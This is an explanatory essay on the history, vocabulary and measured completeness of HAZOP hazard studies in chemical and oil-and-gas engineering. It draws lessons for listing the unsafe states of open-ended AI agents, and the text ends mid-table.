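# Systematically enumerating the unsafe states of open-ended AI agents

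## Hazard studies and the safety specifications of AI agents

A hazard study is an organised search for the ways a system can injure people or damage property and the environment. Chemical engineers have carried out such studies since the 1960s, usually before they build a plant. They most often use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design section by section and uses a short list of prompting words to think of departures from what the designers intended. The team produces a long table of things that can go wrong.

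Developers of AI agents need a similar list. An agent is an AI system that acts as well as answers. It runs programs, edits files, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Anyone who wants it to avoid harm has to define harm, either for the agent in training or for the software that watches it. A checking program can't apply a rule like "Do no damage", so the definition has to list particular states that the agent must stay out of, or particular actions that carry a penalty. That list may be short for a machine with one job in one place. It is not obvious that anyone can write an adequate one for an agent that takes on whatever task a user types. Process engineers have about sixty years of practice at something close to it, so their record is a sensible place to look.

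### From a phenol plant to a legal requirement

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, where managers used a technique called critical examination to question their own decisions. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee decided to try the technique on the design of a new phenol plant. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months. The team began by asking for alternatives to each feature of the design, and later switched to asking how the process might deviate and what would follow, which is the core of HAZOP. The study is usually dated to 1963, though Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates it to 1964.

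ICI had commercial reasons to persist with the method. Its plants were growing fast, and Crawley recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. Engineers tested the developed method on a boiler plant in 1968. Trevor Kletz, the ICI safety adviser sometimes credited with inventing HAZOP, was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in the phenol study, and began advocating the method afterwards.

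H. G. Lawley published the first public account of HAZOP in 1974. In the same year, a cloud of 40 tons of cyclohexane exploded at Flixborough in England, killing 28 people and injuring 89, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Shortly afterwards, the Institution of Chemical Engineers offered its first HAZOP course, with tutors from ICI, and filled every place.

Legal requirements came later, again after a disaster. OSHA (1992), the US workplace-safety regulator, traced its rule on process safety to the 1984 release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. It had looked at American producers and users of the same chemical and found that its standards did not specifically cover process hazards. The rule requires employers to perform a process hazard analysis (PHA), the general name for studies of this kind. HAZOP is one accepted method. J. J. Keller's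 *Process hazard analysis*, which reproduces a parallel rule of the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists HAZOP alongside checklists, what-if reviews and other methods. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call it a cornerstone of the risk assessments that Europe's Seveso directives on major accidents require.

An entry in the table can be very specific. In 1984 a team studying drilling on the Clyde oil platform noticed that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that separates gas from returning drilling mud. Crawley adds that the Deepwater Horizon rig had an off-the-shelf degasser with no such calculation behind it, and that the inflow of hydrocarbons blew its seal and released gas into the drilling area. The Clyde entry was useful because engineers read it and made the seal deeper. HAZOP tables are written in prose for people who can change a design, whereas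 much of what an AI developer needs must be given to a program.

### The vocabulary, on one cooling circuit

*Hazard & Operability Studies*, a tutorial by the software supplier Lihoutech, uses a cooling-water circuit as its example. The same circuit will illustrate most of the terms here. Suppose it cools a chemical reactor.

The *design intent* is what a section of the plant should do, including the normal range of its variables. Here, the intent is to keep water circulating at or below a certain temperature. A *deviation* is a departure from that intent, such as "no flow" or water that arrives too hot. Lihoutech warns against confusing a deviation with its cause. For example, pump failure is a cause of the deviation "no flow".

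A *hazard*, or unsafe state, is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a reactor full of hot, reacting liquid with no cooling. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, defines the term more loosely as a "source of potential harm", which would cover the liquid itself. The narrower sense suits agents better, because a program can test whether a system is in a given state. A *scenario* is the whole chain from cause to consequence. For example, the pump seizes, circulation stops, the reactor overheats, and the vessel bursts and injures an operator. One hazard usually belongs to many scenarios, since a closed valve or a blocked filter would also leave the same reactor without cooling.

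A *safety specification* states what an agent must not do or bring about, in a form that training or a checking program can use. One example is "Never write to a file outside the project folder", which a program can check by comparing each file's path with the folder's. An *open-ended agent* is an AI system that pursues goals given in ordinary language, with general tools, in settings its designers did not specify. An assistant with a browser, a mailbox and a payment card that is told to "sort out my trip to the conference" is an open-ended agent. A program that only files invoices doesn't meet this definition, however capable its underlying model is.

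### In what sense a plant is bounded

Pressure in even a single vessel can take any value in a continuous range, so no team could examine every state individually. HAZOP is possible because engineers can sort those states into a small number of kinds.

For example, the design intent might give a section normal ranges for four variables: flow, pressure, temperature and level. "More pressure" then stands for every pressure above the range, and "less pressure" for every pressure below it, so two phrases cover infinitely many abnormal values. The standard set of seven guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) makes 28 pairings with the four variables. Many are meaningless, such as "reverse temperature", and a commonly used table keeps just 13.

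If each of the four variables can be low, normal or high, the section has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. One is normal, eight have a single variable out of range, and the other 72 have two or more out of range. A table that pairs one guide word with one variable is short because it does not list those 72. A team may still find them by following a cause through the plant, but this depends on the team.

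The number of sections is also finite, because the team works from a fixed drawing. OSHA requires employers to compile written information about the process before any hazard analysis starts. Under IEC 61882, a study "can only consider those parts that appear on the design representation" (quoted in Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882*, 2017). This limit allows the study to be completed. A medium-sized plant with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping needs about 40 meetings.

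A hazard study requires someone to know what each part of the system is for. The IEC tells teams to divide a system into parts whose intent they can adequately define. Without an intent to compare against, the guide word "more" has no meaning.

A hazard study is "bounded" in that a few variables, a fixed drawing and a known intent limit the kinds of deviation a team must consider, though not the causes or consequences of those deviations. Pasman and Rogers report that Kletz warned of dangerous conditions that nobody can read from a drawing but that a team member happens to know about. ICI designed the method for large plants running steadily, and the bounds are weakest when a plant is not. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies and found that they differed in how they handled start-up, shutdown and maintenance,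 which are likely to be distinctly more hazardous than normal running.

The conference assistant has none of these bounds in the same form. Nobody can draw the websites and mailboxes it will touch in advance, since they depend on the task. It has no settled list of variables. The user states the intent in one sentence, after any study is over, and leaves most of it unsaid. For example, the user does not think to add that the assistant should leave a relative's booking on the same card alone.

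The method may still apply to agents. IEC allows a "part" to be a step in a procedure or even a clause in a contract, and counts data and software as material. Anyone can list deviations from "Send the invitation", such as sending no invitation, sending too many, or sending one to the wrong person. A team can certainly fill in a table for an agent, but it is uncertain how good the table would be.

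### Three tests for a list

A list of unsafe states is *complete* if it contains every hazard of the system. It is *sufficient* if the risk from whatever it omits is acceptable. It is *expressible* if somebody can turn each entry into a cost function or a constraint that a machine can check. A cost function assigns a positive number to unsafe states or actions, and a constraint sets a limit that the agent must respect.

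Claims that HAZOP is complete often confuse completeness in the deviations it considers with completeness in the hazards it identifies. Rushton and colleagues credit the method with a high level of completeness in deviations, which follows from the way the guide words work. Completeness in hazards depends on the team, which can consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence. Crawley describes an offshore water tank that collapsed although it had a vent. The vent line sloped so that rainwater could collect and briefly seal it, and a vacuum formed in the tank. The investigators settled on this explanation only when they ran a HAZOP after the collapse and one guide word set a team member thinking. The drawings had shown the slope, but Crawley thinks a HAZOP beforehand would probably have missed the problem.

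Whether a list of scenarios is sufficient depends on the risk from those it omits. If each omitted scenario *i* happens *f*ᵢ times a year and does damage *c*ᵢ each time, the residual risk is the sum of *f*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ over the omitted scenarios. Omitting a single explosion can therefore make a list inadequate, even if omitting a hundred trivial scenarios would not. To be acceptable under British offshore law, risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that any further safety measure would require time, money and trouble grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

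A risk estimate can't include scenarios that nobody has thought of, and a good safety record is weaker evidence than it looks that none were missed. Rushton and colleagues remark that fifteen or so years of satisfactory operation would not show that such problems are absent. If an overlooked scenario occurs at random once a century on average, which is far too often for a major explosion, a plant still has about an 86% chance of running for fifteen years without seeing it. Pasman and Rogers accept that doubt about missing scenarios remains even after a laborious HAZOP, and want operators to keep learning from upsets and near misses.

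Limiting the harm a system can do improves sufficiency without lengthening the list. Kletz noticed that Flixborough was so destructive because an inefficient process needed a huge stock of dangerous chemicals. His 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" recommended keeping less. A smaller stock limits the damage from every leak, including leaks whose causes nobody foresaw. The equivalent for the conference assistant would be to take away the payment card, or to cap it at the price of one train ticket. ICI's record in these years is encouraging. According to Flavell-While, deaths from process risks fell from four per hundred million working hours in 1968 to almost none by 1982. But Kletz was changing a great deal at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to HAZOP.

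Plants have their clearest advantage in expressibility. Pasman and Rogers describe an early-warning system for a catalytic cracking unit in an oil refinery that tracks six variables, each with a numerical safe range. The system raised an alarm when regenerator temperature and air flow fell below their limits. "Low air flow" needed almost no translation into code. "The assistant sends a message that humiliates the user" may be just as real a hazard, but no sensor can measure humiliation, so a developer would have to rely on a fallible judge, human or machine.

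A specification can easily have some of these properties without the others. "The agent must never cause harm" covers every unsafe state, in a sense, but no program can check it. A rule against deleting files is easy to check and leaves out nearly every other hazard. A rule that forbids every action would pass all three tests, but the agent would be useless. HAZOP, which stands for "hazard and operability", offers some protection against this problem because the team looks for operability problems as well as hazards, and so would count a plant that is safe only because it never runs as a failure.

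Completeness is also the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires a list of the real hazards to compare against. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, argues that completeness is possible, contrary to the common view. In his method, analysts write down all the objects in a system, with their properties and relations, and show that the analysis covers every hazard expressible in that vocabulary. They must then ask what the vocabulary leaves out. Drew Rae, in the same exchange, objected that this works only for someone who has a complete causal model of the system and keeps it accurate. Ladkin replied that engineers had long dismissed formal methods in software as similarly impractical, and that several firms now routinely deliver critical software demonstrably free of run-time errors. His reply has force for a system that does not change, but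 Rae's condition looks much harder to meet for an open-ended agent, since each new task can bring in objects that were not in the vocabulary.

Ladkin also gives an example that suggests caution about completeness figures. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, used formal analysis to show that a worked example in a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson was not a complete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had also missed.

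In practice, a study's completeness is the share of hazards on a reference list that the study found. Suppose a study finds 45 of the 60 hazards on such a list and scores 75%, but the plant really has 80 hazards. The study's true completeness is 56% if it found none of the 20 hazards missing from the list, and 81% if it found all of them.

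## Eight teams examine one separator vessel

In *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator*, Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026) gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing and compared each team's table with a reference list of 54 scenarios that three experts had agreed on. The best team found 19 of the 54.

The drawing shows a separator, a pressure vessel common in oil and gas production. Wells produce a mixture of gas, water and condensate (a light liquid hydrocarbon), and the mixture settles into layers inside the vessel. The gas flows to a compressor. The condensate and water leave through separate pipes, and a pump helps move the water. The system is simple by the standards of chemical engineering, so it makes a good first example of a HAZOP.

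### How a team works through the vessel

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people. The chairperson should know the method well and be independent of the plant's operator. The others are typically the engineers responsible for design, process, electrical systems and instruments, plus the manager who will run the plant. Preferably, someone other than the chairperson should take the minutes.

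The team begins by choosing a node. The consultancy Primatech usually treats each major vessel as one node and each pipe into or out of it as another, so the separator and its gas outlet would be separate nodes. Some companies combine vessels and pipes into larger nodes to save time, at the risk of missing scenarios. Primatech expects different ways of dividing a plant to give equivalent results, but says nobody has proved this. Primatech allows two to four hours for a node of medium complexity.

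The process designer then explains the design intent. For the separator, this might be to split the mixture into gas, condensate and water while keeping the pressure between 5 and 12 bar above atmospheric, the low-pressure and high-pressure alarm settings. The condensate should also contain no water, but a team that copies flow, pressure, temperature and level from a checklist may never write down that requirement. Primatech finds that teams often work from a checklist this way, and thinks they probably miss scenarios as a result.

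Next, the team pairs guide words with variables. Some pairings need interpretation. For example, "as well as composition" can mean contamination, such as water in the condensate.

For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. If a cause is credible and its consequences matter, the team judges whether the safeguards already in the design are enough. If they are not, it records the problem and names someone to deal with it. The meeting is for finding problems, so the chairperson should cut short any long discussion of solutions. The team then looks for other causes of the same deviation before moving on to the next guide word. After the last guide word, it colours in the pipe on the drawing and starts on the next one. At the end it reviews the whole drawing, using extra guide words.

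The New South Wales Department of Planning says the guide words ensure that a team's questions "explore every conceivable way" operation could depart from the intent. The separator experiment tests roughly that claim.

### One row in full

Mukharror and colleagues print part of one team's worksheet. Its first row concerns a shutdown valve on the gas outlet. In the terms used here, it reads as follows:

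| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Separator vessel |
| Deviation | More pressure |
| Cause | The shutdown valve on the gas outlet fails closed |
| Consequence | Pressure rises until the vessel leaks or ruptures, with possible fire or explosion, injuries, pollution and lost production |
| Safeguards | High-pressure alarm at 12 bar; automatic shutdown at 13.5 bar; relief valve; gas detectors; fire detector that sets off a water deluge |
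| Ranking | Severity 5, likelihood 3, risk 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Recommendation | None shown |

The team wrote "blocked or restricted outlet" in the deviation column, but strictly speaking, the blockage is a cause, and the deviation is the high pressure it produces.

The safeguards act in sequence. At 12 bar an alarm prompts the operator to act. If the pressure still reaches 13.5 bar, an automatic system closes the inlet valve. If that fails too, a relief valve opens and releases gas into a pipe built for the purpose. The gas and fire detectors only limit the damage after a leak and have no effect on the pressure.

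If the team had doubts about these safeguards, it could recommend, for example, that the instrument engineer check whether the alarm and the automatic shutdown depend on the same pressure sensor, since one faulty sensor would then disable both. The team would list the safeguards even if it was satisfied with them. The New South Wales Department of Planning insists on this so that nobody later removes a safeguard without knowing its purpose.

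The same worksheet has two rows for the inlet valve closing by mistake. In one, pressure builds up in the pipe from the well, and the risk score is 15. In the other, the only consequence is lost production, which is an operability problem rather than a hazard, and the score is 6. A third cause, a blocked demister (a pad that catches droplets in the gas), could burst the vessel just as the closed outlet valve could, but the team thought it much less likely and scored it 5.

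This row does well on expressibility. An instrument continuously checks the constraint "pressure above 13.5 bar", and the check works for every cause of high pressure inside the vessel, including causes nobody wrote down.

### What the eight teams found

Each team had its own facilitator and followed the IEC standard. The three experts who wrote the reference list each had more than 12 years' experience of oil and gas facilities. They started from a table in an American Petroleum Institute recommended practice, which lists 29 ways a pressure vessel can get into one of seven abnormal conditions, such as overpressure or a leak. They removed 11 that they judged not to apply to this drawing. For each of the remaining 18, they wrote down every scenario they could derive from the drawing, 54 in total.

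The teams found between 13 and 19 of these scenarios, or 24.1% to 35.2%. The average was 29.2%. The next table gives the 18 pairs of condition and deviation, the number of scenarios the experts listed under each, and the number of teams that Mukharror and colleagues credited with the pair. ("Deviation" is their word, though many of the entries are causes in the sense used above.)

| Condition | Deviation | Scenarios listed | Teams credited, of 8 |
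|---|---|---|---|
| Overpressure | Blocked or restricted outlet | 3 | 8 |
| Overpressure | Inflow exceeds outflow | 12 | 1 |
| Overpressure | Thermal expansion | 4 | 0 |
| Liquid overflow | Blocked or restricted liquid outlet | 9 | 5 |
| Liquid overflow | Level control failure | 2 | 3 |
| Liquid overflow | Inflow exceeds outflow | 2 | 1 |
| Liquid overflow | Slug of liquid | 2 | 0 |
| Gas escaping through a liquid outlet | Level control failure | 2 | 4 |
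| Gas escaping through a liquid outlet | Open liquid outlet | 1 | 1 |
| Gas escaping through a liquid outlet | Liquid withdrawal exceeds inflow | 2 | 0 |
| Leak | Vibration | 1 | 3 |
| Leak | Corrosion | 5 | 0 |
| Leak | Erosion | 2 | 0 |
| Underpressure | Withdrawal exceeds inflow | 3 | 1 |
| Underpressure | Pressure control failure | 1 | 1 |
| Underpressure | Open outlet | 1 | 0 |
| High temperature | High inlet temperature | 1 | 0 |
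| Low temperature | Temperature control failure | 1 | 0 |

Every team found the blocked outlet. No team found eight of the other pairs, which together contain 18 of the 54 scenarios. The eight teams' pooled tables would therefore have covered at most 36 scenarios, or two thirds of the list, with eight times the work of one team.

Surprisingly, no team's results include "more temperature" or "less temperature", which are among the most ordinary deviations in HAZOP. Rushton and colleagues credited the method with a high level of completeness in deviations, but these results suggest that real teams can fall short even in identifying deviations.

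Corrosion is harder to find with guide words. All five corrosion scenarios begin with a blockage on the water side, such as a clogged pump strainer, and end with a leak from the condensate pipe. Presumably the blocked water leaves with the condensate instead and corrodes the pipe. A team could find these scenarios from "as well as composition", but it would have to think of contamination, then of slow damage to a pipe in a different node. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, adds a "loss of containment" deviation to cover such damage.

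Teams with more experienced facilitators tended to do better, though even the best team missed 35 scenarios. The facilitators had between 4 and 19 years of experience. Mukharror and colleagues report an R² of 0.676 between experience and score, so experience statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in scores. With only eight teams, this estimate is very rough (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.1 to above 0.9).

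### How far to trust the 29%

The experts had the industry table in front of them as they wrote the reference list, so the score partly measures how closely a team's brainstorming matched a particular checklist. They may also have left out real hazards. For example, they marked external fire as not applicable, although Mukharror and colleagues name fire exposure among the causes that a pressure vessel study should consider.

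The list also counts some causes several times, since its 54 scenarios have only about 25 distinct causes. For example, a control valve failing closed on the water pump's outlet appears four times, because it can overpressure the separator, overpressure the pump, send liquid into the compressor, or lead to corrosion of the condensate pipe. A team that recorded only the first of these consequences would score one out of four. This is less serious than missing the valve failure entirely, but it still matters, because a safeguard against one consequence may not protect against the others.

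A team scored a point only if its worksheet stated both the cause and the consequence. But many HAZOP teams record only their important findings, which the New South Wales Department of Planning considers acceptable in most cases. Some of the eight teams may have discussed high temperature, decided that it was not a problem, and recorded nothing. A reader of the worksheets can't tell these teams from teams that never considered it.

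The reported figures are also inconsistent. The eight teams' scores add up to 126 findings, but the total would be only 105, and the average at most 24%, even if every team credited with a pair had found every scenario under it. Mukharror and colleagues do not explain the difference, so their figures are best treated as approximate.

Finally, the teams examined only one vessel, on a drawing made for the exercise. A team studying a working plant would normally include people who had run it, and the team could also review past incidents. Earlier measurements of completeness range from 22% for a distillation unit in 1982 to much higher figures in Finnish tests of hazard methods against real incidents.

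Process Improvement Institute gives a far more favourable account. It had pairs of equally expert teams study the same unit at several sites, and reports that their findings overlapped by 80% and that each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios found by the other. It publishes no data with this claim, and it sells the service in question. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure agreement between teams and don't count scenarios that both teams missed. All eight separator teams missed corrosion, though they agreed perfectly about the blocked outlet.

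More usefully, the consultancy says that 70–80% of major accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or maintenance rather than steady operation, and that over 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited did not cover these phases properly. The separator list also has no separate entries for start-up or shutdown. If it had included them, the teams might have scored even lower.

More lenient scoring would raise the 29%, perhaps by a lot. Eight pairs that nobody recorded are much harder to explain away, because the industry table that contains them was available to anyone.

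The relief valve opens at high pressure regardless of the cause, so it should give some protection in the nine scenarios where liquid can't leave the separator and the pressure rises, which seven of the eight teams missed. It would not help with corrosion, which can cause a leak at normal pressure, or with thermal expansion in the condensate pipe, where liquid trapped between closed valves warms up and has no room to expand.

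The teams did best on overpressure, the condition that most often causes pressure-vessel failures. Mukharror and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis in which it was the direct cause of 45.2% of failures, so more than half had other causes. They also cite a 2017 dissertation in which incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5% of incidents. That figure includes incidents at plants that had done no hazard analysis, so it is weak evidence of how often a competent HAZOP misses a scenario that later occurs.

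### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

The experts could build on an existing industry table for pressure vessels. Nobody has an equivalent table for the conference assistant. *Capture-recapture* estimates the total number of hazards without one, using only the overlap between two independent lists.

Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, then the first catch was probably about half the population. For hazards, let one team find *n*₁ and another find *n*₂, with *m* in common. The second team found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding all the others, it has found the same share of the total *N*, so *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, which gives

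*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

One separator team found 17 scenarios and another found 19. The published results do not include their overlap, but if they had 12 in common, the estimated total would be *N* = 17 × 19 / 12, or about 27. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version, which corrects for bias in small samples, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, and also gives about 27. Together the two teams would have found 17 + 19 − 12 = 24 scenarios, so the estimate implies that they both missed only about three. But the reference list has 54, so they would have missed 30. The first formula would give about 54 only if the teams had just six scenarios in common.

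The estimate is too low because it assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams find the obvious ones, and their agreement on those makes each look more thorough than it is. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports simulations of two people checking software for 30 defects. In one setting, 10 defects are easy to find and 20 are hard, and each inspector has a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. On average each inspector finds 5.5 defects, and about 2.1 of these are found by both. The formula then gives about 15 defects in total, half the true number. More skilful inspectors, with chances of 72% and 8%, would find more defects, but the estimate would still be about 15.

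El Emam and Laitenberger nevertheless recommend Chapman's version for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because an inaccurate count can still lead to the right decision. An estimate that is too low can lead people to stop looking too soon. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, however, concludes that no capture-recapture model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

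Matching errors push the estimate the other way. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost", an animal they never catch again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how ghosts inflate the estimated population. Two teams that describe one hazard in different words produce the same effect, because it looks like two hazards, each found by only one team.

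This difficulty arises in practice. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment in Britain. One contractor had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, where the other had only "human error". Halfway through the project, the contractors had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, which gave an estimated total of 84. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and the estimate had dropped to 47, one more than the 46 they had found between them.

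Part of that drop came from optional features that the project had abandoned. Without them, the halfway estimate would have been about 68. Caseley and colleagues think the contractors' studies had also matured, which is plausible. But a different auditor matched the lists the second time, and might have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard.

A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one, if the matching is sound. It shows that the teams missed a lot, whereas a low estimate may only show that they think alike. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a high estimate for a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two matched groups of staff, each using a different hazard analysis method, identified 61 and 72 risks. Only about a third of the risks on each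 list matched risks on the other, and Chapman's formula gave an estimated total of 190.

Even 190 may have been too low, because both groups left out some of the same problems. Both worked from a diagram of the tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients passed between organisations, and these were mostly missing from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. One group raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but left it off the final list because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Similarly, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes hospital groups who listed the ways in which treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. They left out missed doses, the failures that staff reported most often.

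## Finnish tests of hazard methods against real incidents

Accident records can reveal hazards that every study team missed, because accidents happen in a plant whether or not anyone has listed their causes. In the 1980s, researchers at VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, used such records to test hazard studies.

### What a finished HAZOP has covered

In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas evaluated HAZOP and work safety analysis, a method for finding accident risks in people's everyday tasks. He compared parallel, independent analyses of the same object to see whether analysts found the same things. He also checked each method's findings against those of other methods and against real accidents. To judge how much the differences mattered, he looked at the number of safety measures each method prompted, the number of accidents and the days of absence.

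The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps. Suokas concluded that one of the main reasons for the gaps was that both methods search more like a heuristic than an algorithm.

An algorithm for listing things is guaranteed to find them all. For example, a program that tests every number from 10 to 99 will list all 21 two-digit primes, and everyone who runs it gets the same list. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually turns up good answers, such as looking for lost keys wherever one last sat down. The search ends when the searcher runs out of places or patience, which may happen before the keys are found.

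HAZOP's guide words generate questions systematically, but people answer them from memory and imagination. A team that has finished its HAZOP has therefore gone through every prompt but considered only a sample of the possible causes and consequences. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. He argues that a team can't answer these questions using HAZOP.

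Suokas and Karvonen (1985), in *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, tested a program that builds fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. They compared its output with manual HAZOPs of part of a phenol plant and of a system for feeding black liquor, a by-product of paper-making. The program gave some causes more accurately than the HAZOPs did, but it missed some hazardous deviations, mainly because its models of the components were incomplete.

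Automation can also produce too many scenarios. Pasman and Rogers describe a later automated HAZOP system in which only about 10–30% of the generated scenarios were correct and useful, though developers of other systems claim much better results.

### Scoring methods on incidents that happened

For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from the FACTS data bank. They treated each description as evidence of the real contributors to an incident, then judged which contributors a method would have identified if a team had applied it to the whole plant.

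One of the four methods was HAZOP. In another, action error analysis, analysts go through an operating procedure and consider what happens if someone omits a step, does it too early, or does it to the wrong object. The other two were failure mode and effect analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, and the management oversight and risk tree, a structured checklist that includes management failures.

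Suppose a fitter reinstalls a valve backwards, a tank starts to fill, and the operator mistakes the high reading for a faulty gauge. The site also has no rule requiring valve tests after maintenance. The reversed valve, the misreading and the missing rule count as three contributors. A method that would have identified only the first scores one out of three.

The four methods as a group, not HAZOP alone, scored 0.55 overall. They scored 0.66 for physical contributors, 0.49 for human ones, and 0.33 for those in management and information. The management score was low even though one of the four methods was designed to look for management contributors. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process.

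Suokas and Pyy also expected the methods to cover management and information mainly in general terms, and less often in the form that contributed to a particular incident. This limits expressibility, because no program can check a general statement such as "communication between shifts is poor", even if it is true and worth recording. A more specific statement, such as "the night shift starts the pump without confirming that maintenance has finished", could become an interlock.

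The experiment's weak point is that the judges decided what a method "would have" found when they already knew what had gone wrong. It is easy to see which guide word leads to a cause once the cause is known. Nearly any judge would say that a HAZOP of a separator would consider high temperature, yet none of the eight teams in the 2026 experiment got credit for it. Hypothetical scoring assumes that the team uses the method well, which probably pushes the figure upward.

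There is also a bias in the other direction. Hazards that a plant had already found and dealt with were less likely to cause incidents, so the sample may contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. The effect was probably modest, because most safety analyses were still voluntary when Suokas wrote his dissertation. On balance, 0.55 looks too high as an estimate of what real teams would have found. It is also weak evidence about rare disasters, which seldom appear in a sample of 69 incidents.

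### Tracing the 22% for a distillation unit

Mukharror and colleagues compare their teams' average of 29% with 22%, which they attribute to a 1982 study of a distillation unit. That study, *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* by Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, gives 35%.

The unit belonged to the Danish company Grindsted Products and separated methanol from another product in batches. The main danger was a methanol release followed by a fire. Company engineers worked with Risø National Laboratory and applied several methods in turn as the design developed. Taylor and colleagues distinguished two measures of completeness: the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds, and the share of the actual risk that it finds, measured as expected loss. They calculated only the first, although the second is closer to what is needed to test sufficiency.

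About 200 significant hazards were visible on the diagrams. HAZOP found 35% of them. Adding an action error analysis brought the total to 99%. A 20-minute session with a checklist drawn from some 2,000 accident reports raised it to 99.5%. Checks during commissioning found the rest, along with about 20 hazards that no diagram could have shown. For example, the drain cocks on a steam jacket pointed at the insulation of another pipe, so opening them would have splashed the operator with hot water. When these 20 are included, HAZOP found about 32% of the hazards.

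The 22% may come from a later count. Taylor (2013), in *Incorporating Human Error Analysis into Process Plant Safety Analysis*, explains that the researchers followed the plant for several years after building it and had several teams analyse it. If the list had grown with experience from 200 hazards to about 320, the same 70 would be 22% of it. This is only a guess, so 35% is the safer figure to quote.

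There is more reason to doubt the 99% figure than the 35% figure. Taylor and colleagues calculated both by assuming they had found every hazard, so their reference list contained only what their own methods had found. Action error analysis supplied nearly two thirds of that list, so it was almost certain to score well against it. They also wrote immediately after commissioning, which is why they called the result a "Half Term Report".

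HAZOP did poorly here partly because the plant ran a batch process, in which the normal state changes at every step. An open valve can be correct at one step and dangerous at the next, but the diagram is the same for both. The team carried out its HAZOP before anyone had written the operating procedures, and overlooked many hazards in which a valve opened by mistake or stayed open from an earlier step.

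The wording of the prompts also made a difference. The team's forms for an earlier design listed only the deviations, while those for the distillation unit also listed common causes. On the equipment that the two designs shared, the team recorded 9 disturbances with the first forms and 19 with the second. Some of the increase must reflect practice, since the team had seen similar equipment before, but Taylor and colleagues thought the list of causes helped most towards the end of a long session, when patience and imagination were low.

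In the last days of testing, the engineers realised that a single controller fault could open the bottom valve of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. They then found from their notes that they had already identified this hazard, one of the most serious, so it would have counted as found. But they had recorded it ambiguously, and although they had made some changes that reduced it, nobody had checked whether those changes were enough.

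### Why the percentages differ

Between 1988 and 1990, eleven European teams analysed the major hazards of one chemical facility in a benchmark exercise run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the facility was an ammonia store, and the aims included comparing methods and data and finding the origin and size of the uncertainties. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports a similar exercise in which seven teams analysed an ammonia store. Like Suokas's parallel analyses, these exercises compare teams with one another, so they measure consistency rather than completeness.

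Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards we need*, summarise studies that checked after incidents whether anyone had predicted the scenario. They report that such studies commonly find that only half of the important scenarios had been identified. This fits the Finnish 0.55, but it may not be independent support, since their summary could well include the Finnish work.

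The widest range comes from an earlier Indonesian study by Mukharror's group, *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025). It compared the safeguards listed in the worksheets of 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities with those on the plant drawings. The safeguards included control systems, alarms, automatic shutdowns and relief valves. Completeness ranged from about 12% to 83%, varied with the facilitator's experience, and tended to improve when teams repeated a study. The low end is surprising because HAZOP teams work from the same kind of drawings. However, a team may have noticed a relief valve without writing it down, and missing a safeguard is different from missing a hazard.

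| Study | What it counted | Reference list | When an item counted as found | Result |
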